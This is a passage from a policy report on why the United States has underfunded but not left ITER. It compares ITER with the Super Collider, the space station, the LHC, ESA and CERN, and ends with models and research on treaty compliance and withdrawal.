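| Fiscal years | Hardware | Cash to ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2024 | 2,352 | 554 |
| 2025 | 144 | 56 |
| 2026 | 171 | 0 |
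| 2027 (requested) | 78 | 0 |
| Later years | 2,443 | 703 |
| Total | 5,187 | 1,313 |

The United States budgeted no cash for ITER in 2026, and the department wants none in 2027. Whether this puts the country in arrears depends on the budgets that the ITER Council adopts and on any credit from earlier payments. The ITER Organization uses members' cash to pay its staff and assemble the parts, and it has to meet those costs whether or not the United States is reassessing its strategy. Missed payments therefore become arrears unless the other members agree to wait.

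The plan also depends on far larger budgets later. If Congress grants the 2027 request, it will still have to provide about $3.15 billion. The department expects to finish in late 2039, which leaves twelve more annual budgets that would have to average about $262 million. At $77.5 million a year, paying the rest would take 41 years. The total includes $1.36 billion for unexpected costs, but even if the project needed none of that, it would still take 23 years at that rate.

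### Why it has underpaid and not left

#### The debt for construction

By the end of fiscal 2026, Congress had provided about half of the $6.5 billion. If the United States left now, it would still owe the other half, about $3.2 billion, under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement. By leaving before the reactor ran, it would mainly avoid the 13% of operating costs it has agreed to pay.

That clause would be a serious obstacle to leaving if the only alternative were paying in full, but a member can also stay and pay less. A budget of $77.5 million is about $185 million below the $262 million a year needed from 2028, so it saves 70% of what the government would save by paying nothing. The United States would keep its vote in the ITER Council and its access to the results, and it could catch up later under an administration that supported the project more. A government with doubts about ITER would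 find it hard to do better by leaving.

The United States has put hardware ahead of cash, which suggests that it does not much fear the debt. Congress provided $93 million more than the department had requested for 2026, and all of the extra money went to hardware. A government worried about its legal position would pay the cash first and let the hardware fall behind, since unpaid cash is the clearer default.

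#### Contracts at home

American companies and laboratories make that hardware. This has probably made it easier to fund, because a member of Congress who votes to end the contribution will often be voting against an employer in their own state or district. The Department of Energy says that American companies in 46 states had won contracts worth more than $1.4 billion by the end of 2024. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that a similar total a year earlier included over $500 million for the department's own laboratories, so private industry's share may be closer to $900 million.

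Tennessee offers evidence both for and against this argument. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the American part of ITER, is in Fleischmann's district, and he now chairs the House subcommittee that decides how much to give it. But Lamar Alexander, the senator behind the attempts in the 2010s to end funding, also came from Tennessee. He thought the money would do more good in other research, some of it at Oak Ridge.

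The contracts also compete with other American contracts for funding. ITER and two domestic research facilities together received about 70% of the federal fusion budget between 2020 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. When the budget is flat, each extra dollar for ITER comes from a fusion laboratory or company elsewhere in the United States. The department's 2027 request would cut ITER funding by $93 million and increase funding for public-private fusion partnerships by $35 million.

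#### Work already done

An advisory panel found that by May 2024 the United States had delivered 60% of its planned components. The largest is the central solenoid, the magnet at the middle of the reactor. Its last two modules were due to reach France in fiscal 2026.

The Super Collider is a reason not to make too much of this, but ITER presents a different choice. The United States would have had to pay most of the remaining $9 billion itself to get any physics out of the Super Collider. At ITER, it can pay its remaining $3.2 billion and get access to all the results, while the other members pay about ten-elevenths of the machine's cost. Their spending is a better reason for the United States to stay than its own past spending.

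#### Who has to act

The simplest explanation may be that leaving ITER now requires a formal act, which it did not in 1998. The government then had to sign an extension to stay in, so opponents in Congress only had to prevent it from signing or paying. Under the 2006 Agreement, membership continues until the executive sends a notice of withdrawal. Congress could try to force a notice by law, but the president could veto that law.

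Opponents in Congress could therefore act only through the budget. They did so in 2008 and 2017, and both times the United States stayed in the project but paid much less than planned. This explanation fits the record better than the debt does, because it accounts for why Congress felt free to make the first cut so soon after the Agreement entered into force. It doesn't explain the department's recent requests, since the executive could give notice of withdrawal at any time. That the department asked for less money instead suggests that it, too, prefers underpaying to leaving, at least while it decides whether to stay.

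The members will again need the American government's approval to extend the ITER Agreement before the 2036 deadline. On this explanation, if the need for approval mattered in 1998, ITER will be in more danger when that decision is due than in an ordinary budget year.

#### How much nine years can prove

No member has used its right to leave. Russia is still in the project despite EU sanctions, and Britain lost its place only because it left the European Union. But nine years is a short test of the American commitment, since a state with a 10% chance of leaving each year would still have a 39% chance (0.9^9) of being a member at the end. The American government was also fairly happy with ITER for most of that time. The current reassessment is the first time since 2017 that an administration has had both serious doubts about the project and a legal right to leave.

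The evidence on underpayment is much stronger because it covers nineteen annual budgets since the Agreement entered into force, including two with very deep cuts. The treaty clearly did not make Congress pay according to plan.

### Later and more expensive

ITER has survived, but it is far behind schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the members first expected to complete construction in 2016 and start experiments in 2020. In 2016 they moved completion to 2025 and full operation to 2035. In 2024 they moved full operation to 2039, so it was only four years closer than it had been in 2016.

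The total cost is harder to establish, partly because each member buys its components at home, in its own currency, and need not tell the others what they cost. The Congressional Research Service gives the original estimate as $10 billion after inflation in one place, and as $12 billion in 2006 (about $18 billion in 2023 dollars) in another. The increases are clearer, at about $5 billion in 2016 and another $5 billion in 2024. Changing the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten accounts for about $1 billion of the second increase.

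There is a better series of cost estimates for the American share. In January 2008, the Department of Energy expected to pay between $1.45 billion and $2.2 billion, or $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion in 2023 dollars. The estimate is now $6.5 billion, so it has doubled or tripled after inflation. That increase is at least as large as the one that helped to end the Super Collider. Congress tolerated it more readily at ITER, perhaps because the yearly sums were smaller. It gave ITER $242 million in 2023, compared with $640 million for the collider thirty years earlier, when a dollar was worth much more.

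Some of ITER's delay comes from splitting the reactor among seven members, the arrangement that keeps them in the project. Each member gets contracts at home, but parts from different continents have to fit together, and one late or faulty part can hold up the rest. A single buyer might have built the reactor faster, but the project would have had less support from the members' governments. The Congressional Research Service lists the division of work among the causes of delay, along with difficult engineering, poor management and the pandemic.

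### Does the treaty protect a badly run project?

Critics can argue that no legislature that was free to choose would have put up with this. The Senate committee would have stopped paying a decade ago, and the money might have gone to private fusion companies. At least 45 of these were operating in 2024, and together they had raised more than $7 billion. In an industry survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, 70% of those companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of 2035, four years before ITER is due to be fully working. If they are right, ITER's members have committed themselves to a machine that will produce its main results too late.

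That survey is weak evidence, because companies that need investors have an incentive to be optimistic, and they were split on whether a fusion plant would be commercially viable in the same period. The Department of Energy's fusion advisers reviewed ten possible facilities in 2024 and rated ITER "absolutely central". They valued what industry had already learned from ITER about making very large parts precisely, a benefit that doesn't depend on when it opens.

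The project is also making progress. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe has finished the last of its sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, and delivered it to the site in France. This answers the charge that ITER will never be built, but it could still be built too late.

The critics are partly right about poor management. ITER's seven members cannot easily cancel the project, so they have less power over its managers than a single government that could cancel it. But they were able to replace the director-general and adopt a more realistic schedule, and the threat of cancellation did not make the Super Collider well run. Yearly votes did limit American taxpayers' losses by allowing Congress to cancel the Super Collider in 1993. The ITER Agreement makes it harder to do this, and whether that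 is a fault depends on what the finished reactor turns out to be worth.

Underpayment is a poor substitute for cancellation because it does not stop the project and can delay it and raise its cost. The Department of Energy itself lists funding constraints among the factors that affected the cost and schedule of the American contribution. Critics in Congress can then cite the delay as a reason to pay less.

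When the United States withholds money, the other members pay most of the cost of the delay. Suppose it withholds $100 million for a few years, and the delay adds $200 million to the members' shared costs. At its 9.1% share, the United States would pay about $18 million of the increase. Europe, which as host has no right to leave, would pay about $91 million.

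## Other projects that test the comparison

Besides CERN and the Super Collider, a fair test should include annually funded projects that lasted and states that left despite a treaty. The United States helped build the International Space Station and CERN's Large Hadron Collider with money that Congress voted each year. Britain dropped out of ITER even though a treaty covered Europe's share.

The table classifies each state's commitment separately, because a project can continue after a member leaves. "Lasted" means that the state is still taking part or delivered what it promised.

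| | Lasted | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a firm duty to pay | CERN's 25 members; ITER's seven members, though the United States has often underpaid | Yugoslavia and Spain at CERN; Britain in ITER |
| Yearly votes, with no treaty or a weaker agreement | US part in the space station; US share of the Large Hadron Collider; Fermilab | The Super Collider; US part in designing ITER |

The space station and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) are the hardest to classify, because the United States signed an international agreement for each, but with weaker terms than a treaty like ITER's.

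### The space station

In January 1984, President Reagan told NASA, the US space agency, to build a space station. By 1993, Congress had provided $11.4 billion, and NASA had spent most of it designing and redesigning the station without launching any part of it, according to *Space Stations* (Smith, 2005).

On 23 June 1993, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep the station. The next day, the same members voted by almost two to one to end the Super Collider. The two votes are unusually comparable because both projects were funded yearly and had rising costs, and Congress was anxious to cut the deficit. The station was much more expensive than the Super Collider.

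One difference was where the money went. Local contracts helped the space station win support in Congress but did not guarantee a member's vote. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993) reports that members from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the work was done, supported the station almost unanimously. But 18 of California's 52 representatives voted to end it, although more than 4,000 people in the state worked on it. One of the 18 said many of those workers lived in his district.

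The space station also had more foreign support than the Super Collider. In 1988 Canada, Japan and nine European countries agreed to supply the station with hardware worth $8 billion at their own expense. The collider had attracted about $15 million in foreign contributions. Congress had to wait for Japan's contribution to the collider, but the station's partners had already committed themselves.

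The House voted again on 28 June, this time on funding, and the station won by 220 to 196. *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (American Institute of Physics (AIP), 1993) suggests two reasons for the wider margin: NASA's administrator had spent eight hours telephoning members, and many were absent because it was a Monday. In September, the Senate kept the station by 59 votes to 40 (AIP, *Senate Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations*, 1993). Nine days later it supported the collider by nearly the same margin, so only the House treated the two projects very differently.

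#### A weak promise and steady money

The partners signed a new agreement in January 1998, after Russia had joined. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces it in full. Under Article 15, each partner's financial obligations depend on "the availability of appropriated funds", and the partner promises only to make its best efforts to obtain them. Any state can leave on one year's notice, and the agreement sets no exit fee. Disputes go to arbitration only if the states involved agree. On paper, the agreement binds its members less tightly than either the CERN Convention or the ITER Agreement.

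Congress nevertheless funded the station far more steadily than it has funded ITER. The totals below are calculated from Smith's list of the amounts requested and provided each year.

| Fiscal years | Requested ($ billion) | Provided ($ billion) | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1993 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 87% |
| 1994–2005 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 98% |

From 1994 to 2005, NASA's yearly spending on the space station stayed between $1.8 billion and $2.4 billion. These figures are approximate because NASA changed what it counted as station spending. The American budget for ITER has varied more than sevenfold, even though the ITER treaty is much firmer than the station agreement.

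Russia was part of the reason. On 2 September 1993, the White House announced a preliminary agreement to build the station with Russia. The United States wanted Russia to stop exporting missile technology, and in particular to change a contract that would have given India the know-how to make advanced rocket engines. Russia said that changing the contract would cost $400 million. The United States agreed to pay Russia that amount for cooperation on the station, and Russia agreed to follow the international rules on missile exports.

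In June 1994, the House voted 278 to 155 to keep the station, with support up from 50% to 64% in a year (Los Angeles Times (1994)). Russia's entry probably contributed, but NASA had also produced a cheaper design and agreed to a limit of $2.1 billion a year. The Senate's vote in September 1993 is a reason to be cautious about crediting Russia's entry, since it came after the Russian announcement and was slightly less favourable than the previous year's 63 to 34.

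Any financial benefit from Russia's entry was doubtful. NASA claimed that it would save $2 billion, but congressional auditors put the extra costs at $1.8 billion. Russia also delivered the crew's living quarters more than two years late.

But by then the station depended on Russia. Congress had said in 1993 that Russian participation should "enhance and not enable" the project, but the final design needed Russian spacecraft to keep the station in orbit and to bring the crew home in an emergency. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded its other shuttles, and only Russian craft carried people and supplies to the station. Neither country could easily have continued alone.

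#### Twenty-five attempts to end it

Between 1991 and 2000, the station survived 25 attempts in Congress to end it. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the station's chance of surviving them all would have been 7% (0.9^25). Either the usual risk was much lower than 10%, or the votes were not independent. The second is likely, because the same members often voted on the same question again with little new information. For a project with a settled majority, the formula for yearly risk therefore overstates the danger of annual funding.

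The United States stayed in the project but did not deliver everything it had planned. In 2001 the estimated cost rose by almost $5 billion, and the Bush administration cancelled or postponed several parts to limit costs. Without the planned American return vehicle, the station could have a permanent crew of only three, rather than seven. Europe, Canada and Japan had expected their astronauts to fill some of the other four places. They protested, but the United States had promised only its best efforts, so they had little legal ground for a claim.

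Canada nearly left the space station project in February 1994, when its new prime minister decided to end the country's part in it, but he then agreed to a revised role. Under the 1998 agreement, Canada can still leave. The agreement protects the station by requiring Canada to first give the United States the equipment, drawings and spare parts needed to run the Canadian robotic arm. The United States must pay fair compensation for the elements it takes over.

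### The American share of the Large Hadron Collider

In December 1997, the United States agreed to supply CERN with $531 million in parts and services for the LHC. About $200 million was for the accelerator and $331 million was for its two largest detectors (AIP, *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement*, 1997). The United States became an observer at CERN rather than a member, so it did not owe the contributions that CERN assesses on its members.

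The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation signed the LHC agreement with CERN for the United States, but Congress still had to approve the money each year. It had provided $35 million for fiscal 1998, though a congressional aide watching the signing ceremony said that "next year it will be back to square one" (Jackson, 1998, *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement*).

The United States delivered its full contribution to the LHC. AIP's *U.S. Contribution to LHC* (2008) reports that the work was finished within its $531 million budget and before the deadline of 30 September 2008. The deadline had probably moved, since Congress was told in 1997 that the payments would run only to fiscal 2004. By 2008, the LHC itself was three years late.

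The American commitment to the LHC was easier to keep than a commitment to the Super Collider would have been. The whole American share, spread over several years, cost less than the $640 million the Super Collider would have received for construction in fiscal 1994 alone if Congress had not cancelled it. The share was also capped, and AIP's *Outlook on LHC Agreement* (1997) explains that CERN would cover any overruns and had avoided a major risk by using an existing tunnel.

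Congress got these terms because it could refuse to pay. Joe Barton, whose Texas district contained the abandoned Super Collider tunnel, had promised to block every "thin dime" until CERN agreed on how countries would build the next collider. James Sensenbrenner of the House Science Committee objected to the first draft of the agreement. AIP's *Progress Reported on US Contribution for Large Hadron Collider* (1997) records that he won a firmer cap, access to CERN's facilities and a US role in management. He then supported the project.

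Sensenbrenner spoke in favor of the space station in 1993 and accepted the LHC agreement in 1997, but opposed extending the ITER design agreement in 1998. All three projects relied on yearly votes, but he thought nobody could afford ITER, and it had no agreed site or limit on the American share. This suggests he cared more about the likely cost than about the form of the agreement.

American physicists also had a strong reason to defend the money. According to Physics Today's *Four Years after SSC's Demise, US Reaches Agreement on 'Unprecedented' Collaboration* (1998), energy secretary Federico Peña said that about 10% of the cost would buy access for about a quarter of the country's experimental particle physicists. The work went to universities and laboratories in 30 states and Puerto Rico. CERN also needed the parts, and its director-general expected American help to bring completion forward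 by three years.

The case shows that Congress can keep a promise through a decade of annual budgets. But the promise was small and had a fixed end, so it is weaker evidence about a project whose members have to pay for decades without knowing the final cost.

### Britain leaves ITER through Euratom

Britain took part in ITER only through Euratom, which it left along with the European Union on 31 January 2020, according to ITER (2023). A temporary agreement in December 2020 left open the possibility of a new association.

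The ITER Agreement bars its host from withdrawing, but the ban applies to Euratom, not to its member countries, so Britain was able to leave. Euratom still had to provide Europe's 45.6% of the construction cost, with one fewer large country contributing.

Britain's choice in September 2023 is better evidence than its departure in 2020 about whether a laboratory treaty can hold a dissatisfied member, because fusion had almost nothing to do with the decision to leave the European Union. The government decided then to rejoin Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, but to follow its own fusion strategy instead of associating with Euratom (UK government's *UK joins Horizon Europe under a new bespoke deal*). Britain therefore turned down ITER even though it could cooperate with the EU on research.

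According to Nuclear Engineering International, the UK government said British industry had been out of the Euratom and ITER programmes for so long that the effect could not be reversed. British companies had missed several years of large construction contracts. The government planned to spend up to £650 million on other fusion programmes by 2027. Research Professional News' *Withdrawal from EU’s Euratom nuclear programme enables UK to ‘almost double’ fusion* reports that this would nearly double the country's fusion research budget.

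The United States had also been out of ITER for about four years when it returned in 2003, but construction had not started, so its companies could still compete for the work. Britain, by contrast, was absent while other countries' companies were building the reactor. Contracts at home give a member a reason to stay, but a state that has left has less reason to return once those contracts have gone elsewhere.

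### Russia after 2022

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia's partners ended some joint projects and kept others. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and let their cooperation agreement expire in November 2024. The European Space Agency stopped working with Russia on the ExoMars mission but continued to work with it on the International Space Station. Russia remained in ITER.

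The other partners ended the cooperation in these cases, so the breaks are not defection as defined earlier. They show that a treaty can also protect a member from being removed. Russia had never been a member of CERN, so the Council only had to let an agreement expire. Neither the ITER agreement nor the space station agreement has a clause that lets the other partners expel Russia.

Practical dependence suggests the same conclusion. Russia makes components for ITER, and the space station has relied on Russian spacecraft. But ExoMars also relied on Russian hardware, including the rocket and the landing platform, and Europe accepted a delay of several years to replace them. Dependence therefore made a break harder but not impossible. Replacing Russia on the space station would have been harder still because a crew was already in orbit.

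Science Business's *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) notes that any new formal tie between Britain and ITER would need the agreement of the project's founding members, including Russia. Russia, although under European sanctions, could therefore still refuse entry to Britain, which had helped pay for the reactor.

### The European Space Agency's two kinds of programme

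The European Space Agency (ESA) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It runs two kinds of programme under one convention, with the same member states, parliaments and courts. All members must pay for its scientific programme and basic activities, but they can choose whether to join other programmes, such as rockets and most large spacecraft for human use.

The convention dates from 1975. Slovenia's ratification law, Uradni list RS's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije (MKEVA)* (2024), includes the English text. The convention's main financial rules are as follows.

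| | Mandatory activities | Optional programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Every member | Every member that has not formally opted out |
| Member's share | Based on national income, up to 25% | Based on national income unless the participants agree otherwise |
| Total funding | Unanimous decision for five years | Set programme by programme |
| Yearly budget | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of the participants |

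The members fix the mandatory total for five years but replace it after three, so the existing total still has two years to run when they negotiate the next one. A finance minister therefore has no easy way to get an immediate cut. But any single member can also block an increase, so the rule should make funding steady but not generous.

Optional programmes let a reluctant member stay out without leaving the agency. A member that joins one must normally pay at least a quarter of the percentage it pays towards the mandatory budget, so a country that pays 16% of that budget would pay at least 4% of the programme's cost. The other participants can waive this minimum if they all agree.

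The space station is an example of the optional kind. Britain signed the station agreement but paid nothing towards the station. Smith adds that budget problems led ESA to cancel several pieces of station hardware, although it completed its laboratory, Columbus. By the end of 2003, ESA had spent €4.1 billion of the €5.1 billion it expected the station to cost.

These facts fit the idea that optional programmes are easier to cut, but they cover only one programme. A better test would compare what members promised with what they paid for mandatory and optional programmes over several five-year periods. Even that comparison would reflect more than the programmes' legal terms. Governments join optional programmes partly to win contracts, and the convention requires ESA to distribute work fairly among members, taking into account what they pay. An optional rocket with factories in three large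 countries may therefore be safer from cuts than a mandatory telescope with few industrial supporters.

ESA is also stricter than CERN about debt. A member loses its general vote once its arrears exceed one year's contributions, compared with two years' at CERN. Either side in a dispute can insist on arbitration, and the result is final. A state that leaves must still pay its share of contracts that ESA signed under budgets the state was contributing to. Leaving ESA therefore costs more than leaving CERN, but it doesn't carry the much larger construction debt that leaving ITER does.

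### What goes with survival

The surviving commitments share several features besides their legal form. Other countries usually depended on the work, domestic companies or laboratories received much of the money, and the larger projects often had some foreign policy value. The space station had all three by the end of 1993. The Super Collider had large contracts, mainly in Texas, but almost no foreign partners who would suffer if it ended.

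These features are hard to separate because they often have the same cause. When a state contributes components, its own industry gets contracts and its partners come to depend on the parts. Cancelling then angers both voters and allies, and nobody can tell from one surviving project which group mattered more. A project that lasts twenty years also has twenty years to build up suppliers and partners, so some of what looks like a cause of survival may be a result of it.

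Four yes-or-no factors (a firm treaty, dependent partners, contracts at home and foreign-policy value) can combine in 16 ways, so the ten entries in the first table cannot cover them all, and most of the informative combinations are missing. There is no example of a large project with a firm treaty but no contracts at home and no partners who needed it, probably because governments would have had no reason to start one.

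The result also depends on how one counts.

| Way of counting | Lasted with a firm treaty | Lasted on yearly votes |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's members and ITER's members as one case each | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Each current member of CERN and ITER separately | 32 of 35 | 3 of 5 |
| As in the first row, but with the space station and LHC agreements counted as firm treaties | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

Yearly votes do better on the first count, and treaties do better on the other two. The second count looks the most impressive, but CERN's members are far from 25 independent tests because they share one laboratory and one set of rules. The third depends on a legal judgement about two agreements. The ten cases can support either answer, and they are too few to show that a treaty makes a state stay.

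These cases do show that a firm treaty is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a country contributing. The United States kept its promise to CERN and helped to complete the space station without one, while Spain and Yugoslavia showed at CERN that a treaty does not guarantee continued support. The comparison between the station and ITER also counts against the idea that firmer legal terms bring steadier payments, at least from the US Congress.

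## Theory and statistics on why states keep or leave treaties

Economists and political scientists have studied when governments keep their promises to each other outside scientific laboratories, using models and counts of exits from hundreds of international organizations. In the models, if a member loses a fixed amount by leaving, that loss can keep it in permanently as long as its alternatives stay the same, but only delays its exit if they keep improving. The counts show that states rarely leave, but it is much harder to show that treaties are why they stay.

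### The commitment problem

A government can make a plan in good faith and later prefer not to carry it out, even if its goals haven't changed. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper mostly about economic policy. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once houses are there, it would rather protect them than let them flood. People expect this, so they build anyway, and the government ends up paying for the defences it had ruled out.

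A shared laboratory can have the same problem. Suppose states X and Y each promise to pay 60 for a machine that is worth 100 to X and 70 to Y. Y builds its half first. X could then pay only 30. The machine would open several years late and be worth 85 to X and 55 to Y.

| | X's gain | Y's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay in full | 40 | 10 |
| X underpays after Y has built its half | 55 | −5 |
| Y stays out and there is no machine | 0 | 0 |

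Once Y has built its half, X gains 15 by underpaying. Y can foresee this, so it stays out, and X loses the 40 it would have gained from an honest partnership. If a treaty made underpayment cost X more than 15, Y would join and both would be better off. A state can therefore benefit from an agreement that would punish it for underpaying. Japan was in roughly Y's position when the United States asked it to help pay for the Super Collider, although Japan may not have wanted the machine on any terms.

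X's goals never change in this example, but in practice an election can replace the government that made the promise with one that dislikes the project. A penalty of 15 might do very little to make that new government keep the promise.

### A model of leaving

Let *V* be the value to a member of staying, after it has paid its contributions, *A* the value of its best alternative, and *C* the cost of leaving. The cost includes any exit debt, payments during the notice period, lost contracts and damage to the state's reputation. The member stays as long as

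*V* + *C* > *A*

Suppose staying is worth 100 to a member and the alternative is worth 120. If leaving costs nothing, the member leaves at once. If leaving costs 40, the member stays, because leaving would then be worth only 80. If nothing changes, it will make the same choice every year, so the fixed exit cost prevents exit altogether.

Now suppose the alternative grows by 10% a year. It is worth 132 after one year and about 145 after two, so the member leaves after two years despite the exit cost of 40. In general, if the alternative grows at a rate *g*, the member leaves in the first year *n* for which *A*(1 + *g*)^*n* is at least *V* + *C*.

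| Cost of leaving | Alternative stays at 120 | Alternative grows 10% a year | Alternative grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves at once | Leaves at once | Leaves at once |
| 40 | Never leaves | After 2 years | After 1 year |
| 80 | Never leaves | After 5 years | After 2 years |
| 160 | Never leaves | After 9 years | After 3 years |
| 320 | Never leaves | After 14 years | After 4 years |

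A state that would lose 320 by leaving, rather than 40, stays in the treaty twelve years longer if the value of its alternative grows by 10% a year, but only three years longer if it grows by 40%.

A member may still leave even if membership also becomes more valuable. If membership starts at 100 and the alternative at 120, and both grow by 10% a year, the gap between them grows from 20 to more than 40 in the eighth year, when the member leaves. To keep the member for good, the project has to catch up with the alternative, or the cost of leaving has to rise as fast as the gap.

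CERN's members have been closer to the stable case, because no country has built a rival to the Large Hadron Collider. ITER's members may be moving towards the other case if private fusion companies make as much progress as they promise.

#### Underpaying as a third choice

A member can also stay and underpay. Suppose underpaying is worth 110 to the member in the first example, after any penalty. With no cost of leaving, the member still leaves, because the alternative is worth 120. With a cost of 40, leaving is worth only 80, so the member stays but underpays, because paying in full is worth only 100.

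The exit cost has led a state to stay and underpay instead of leaving, much as the United States seems to have done in ITER. To prevent both departure and underpayment, a treaty also needs a separate penalty for arrears, which the ITER Agreement lacks.

#### When a delay is enough

An alternative can also be attractive only temporarily, for example because a government that dislikes the project loses the next election. If the notice period lasts long enough, the state may cancel its departure and stay permanently, but the treaty's drafters need some luck with the timing.

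### Do treaties change what states do?

States comply with most of their treaties most of the time. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this proves very little, because states mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so preventing cheating takes harsher punishment.

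A treaty with a better compliance record can therefore be less effective. Suppose one treaty requires a state to pay 100, and the state pays in full but would have paid 95 without the treaty. A second treaty also requires 100, and the state pays 70 but would otherwise have paid 30. The second treaty has only 70% compliance, but it raised the payment by 40, compared with 5 for the first.

CERN's record looks less impressive from this point of view. Its members vote on the budget before they owe it, so most owe roughly what they were willing to pay. ITER requires more of its members, and the United States has often underpaid, but it may still have paid much more than it would have without the Agreement. Nobody can observe what Congress would have voted without it, which is the main difficulty in applying the argument to any single project.

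#### The argument between Simmons and von Stein

Political scientists have tried to solve this problem by comparing states that signed a treaty with similar states that did not. Beth Simmons did this in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), which studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Members could delay accepting it indefinitely, so at any time some had made the promise and others had not. Simmons found that members that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions than members in similar economic conditions that had not. She argued that a government damages its reputation more by restricting payments once it has made a public legal promise not to.

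Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the countries that accepted Article VIII differed from the others before they accepted it. The IMF discouraged countries from accepting until they were ready to comply. Because of this selection effect, anyone comparing the two groups would attribute to the treaty the effects of whatever had made the first group ready.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 50 countries have sound finances and restrict payments in 10% of years, 50 have weak finances and restrict them in 50% of years, and the treaty has no effect. If 40 sound countries and 10 weak ones sign, the signatories restrict payments in 18% of years and the others in 42%. A researcher who could not observe the countries' finances would conclude that the treaty had cut restrictions by more than half.

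Von Stein estimated the decision to sign and later behaviour together in one statistical model, to account for differences between states that researchers cannot observe. Most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that her result depended on doubtful assumptions in the model. They matched signatories with non-signatories that had looked equally likely to sign, and still found a substantial effect.

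Neither method fully solves the problem, because matching cannot remove unmeasured differences and modeling them requires assumptions about how they work. Judging by this exchange, treaties probably have some effect, but a smaller one than a simple comparison suggests.

Counting CERN's members as successes for treaty funding may overstate the treaty's effect, because the states that joined were those that wanted a European physics laboratory and expected to be able to pay for it. Many would probably have paid for a long time under a looser agreement.

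Screening is still useful to a project's founders. If a state refuses to sign a clause that would make leaving expensive, the others learn something about its intentions before they spend any money.

### What a reputation is worth

The usual answer to the question of why states keep promises that no court will enforce is that they want other states to believe the next one. Suppose breaking a promise saves a government *G* now and costs it *B* in lost cooperation every year afterwards. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, it should keep the promise when

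*G* < *Bd*/(1 − *d*)

With a loss of 10 a year and a discount factor *d* of 0.9, the damage to a state's reputation has a present value of 90. At 0.7, it is only about 23. A government that expects to lose office soon may care even less, since most of the damage will fall on its successors.

The calculation also assumes that a state that breaks a promise in one field loses cooperation in others. George Downs and Michael Jones questioned this in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002). They argued that a state has several reputations, so breaking an environmental agreement may do little harm to its standing as a military ally. On this view, a state that left a physics laboratory would mainly make it harder for its own physicists to find partners. Spain left CERN and later rejoined on generous terms, which suggests that even this difficulty may not last.

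There is some evidence that leaving damages a state's standing. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue that joining an organization constrains a government, so market analysts and other states may trust it less after it leaves. In a later summary of their research, they report that leaving harms a state's reputation as a reliable partner. But governments often change other policies around the time they leave, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the exit from that of the other changes.

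### The price of making it hard to leave

Treaty drafters can make leaving as hard as they like, but states may then refuse to join. Laurence Helfer described this trade-off in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). An exit clause protects a government if an agreement turns out badly, so the government can sign more treaties and accept stricter terms. But the clause also makes its promise less valuable to its partners, who may invest less if they expect the government to leave. States do use these clauses. Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945.

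Suppose membership is worth 50 to a state if the project goes well. If it goes badly, the state will leave and pay the exit cost *C*. A state that puts the chance of trouble at *p* should join if

50(1 − *p*) > *pC*

- A state that sees a 40% chance of trouble will accept an exit cost of up to 75.
- A state that sees a 60% chance will accept only about 33.

With an exit cost of 30, both states join, but both might leave before long. With an exit cost of 60, the more doubtful state stays out, which is good for the project unless that state was going to pay for half of it.

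Barbara Koremenos studied how governments handle this trade-off in a random sample of 234 agreements. *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports her finding that the terms on duration, exit and disputes vary with the problem the parties face. One way to deal with uncertainty is to commit for a limited time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which she had analysed in an earlier article, came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years because some governments did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would work. Its members made it permanent in 1995. The ITER Agreement's fixed term gives its members a similar chance to reconsider.

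A state also has more reason to want a way out if others can outvote it. CERN and ITER fit this pattern, since CERN relies more on majority votes than ITER does and is easier to leave.

A less drastic option is to let members suspend an obligation temporarily. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested whether this helps in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), using the World Trade Organization's rules on anti-dumping duties, which let a country protect an industry from unfairly cheap imports. Countries with the domestic laws needed to use these duties were more likely to join the organization and promised lower tariffs. Selection may explain part of this too, since a government that plans to open its markets has a reason to pass an anti-dumping law first. CERN's temporary discounts for Spain and Germany gave those members similar flexibility.

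### How often states leave

The most complete count of departures is in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), by the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. They searched a large database of news reports and checked the results against archives and other sources. They included only formal organizations, meaning those with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

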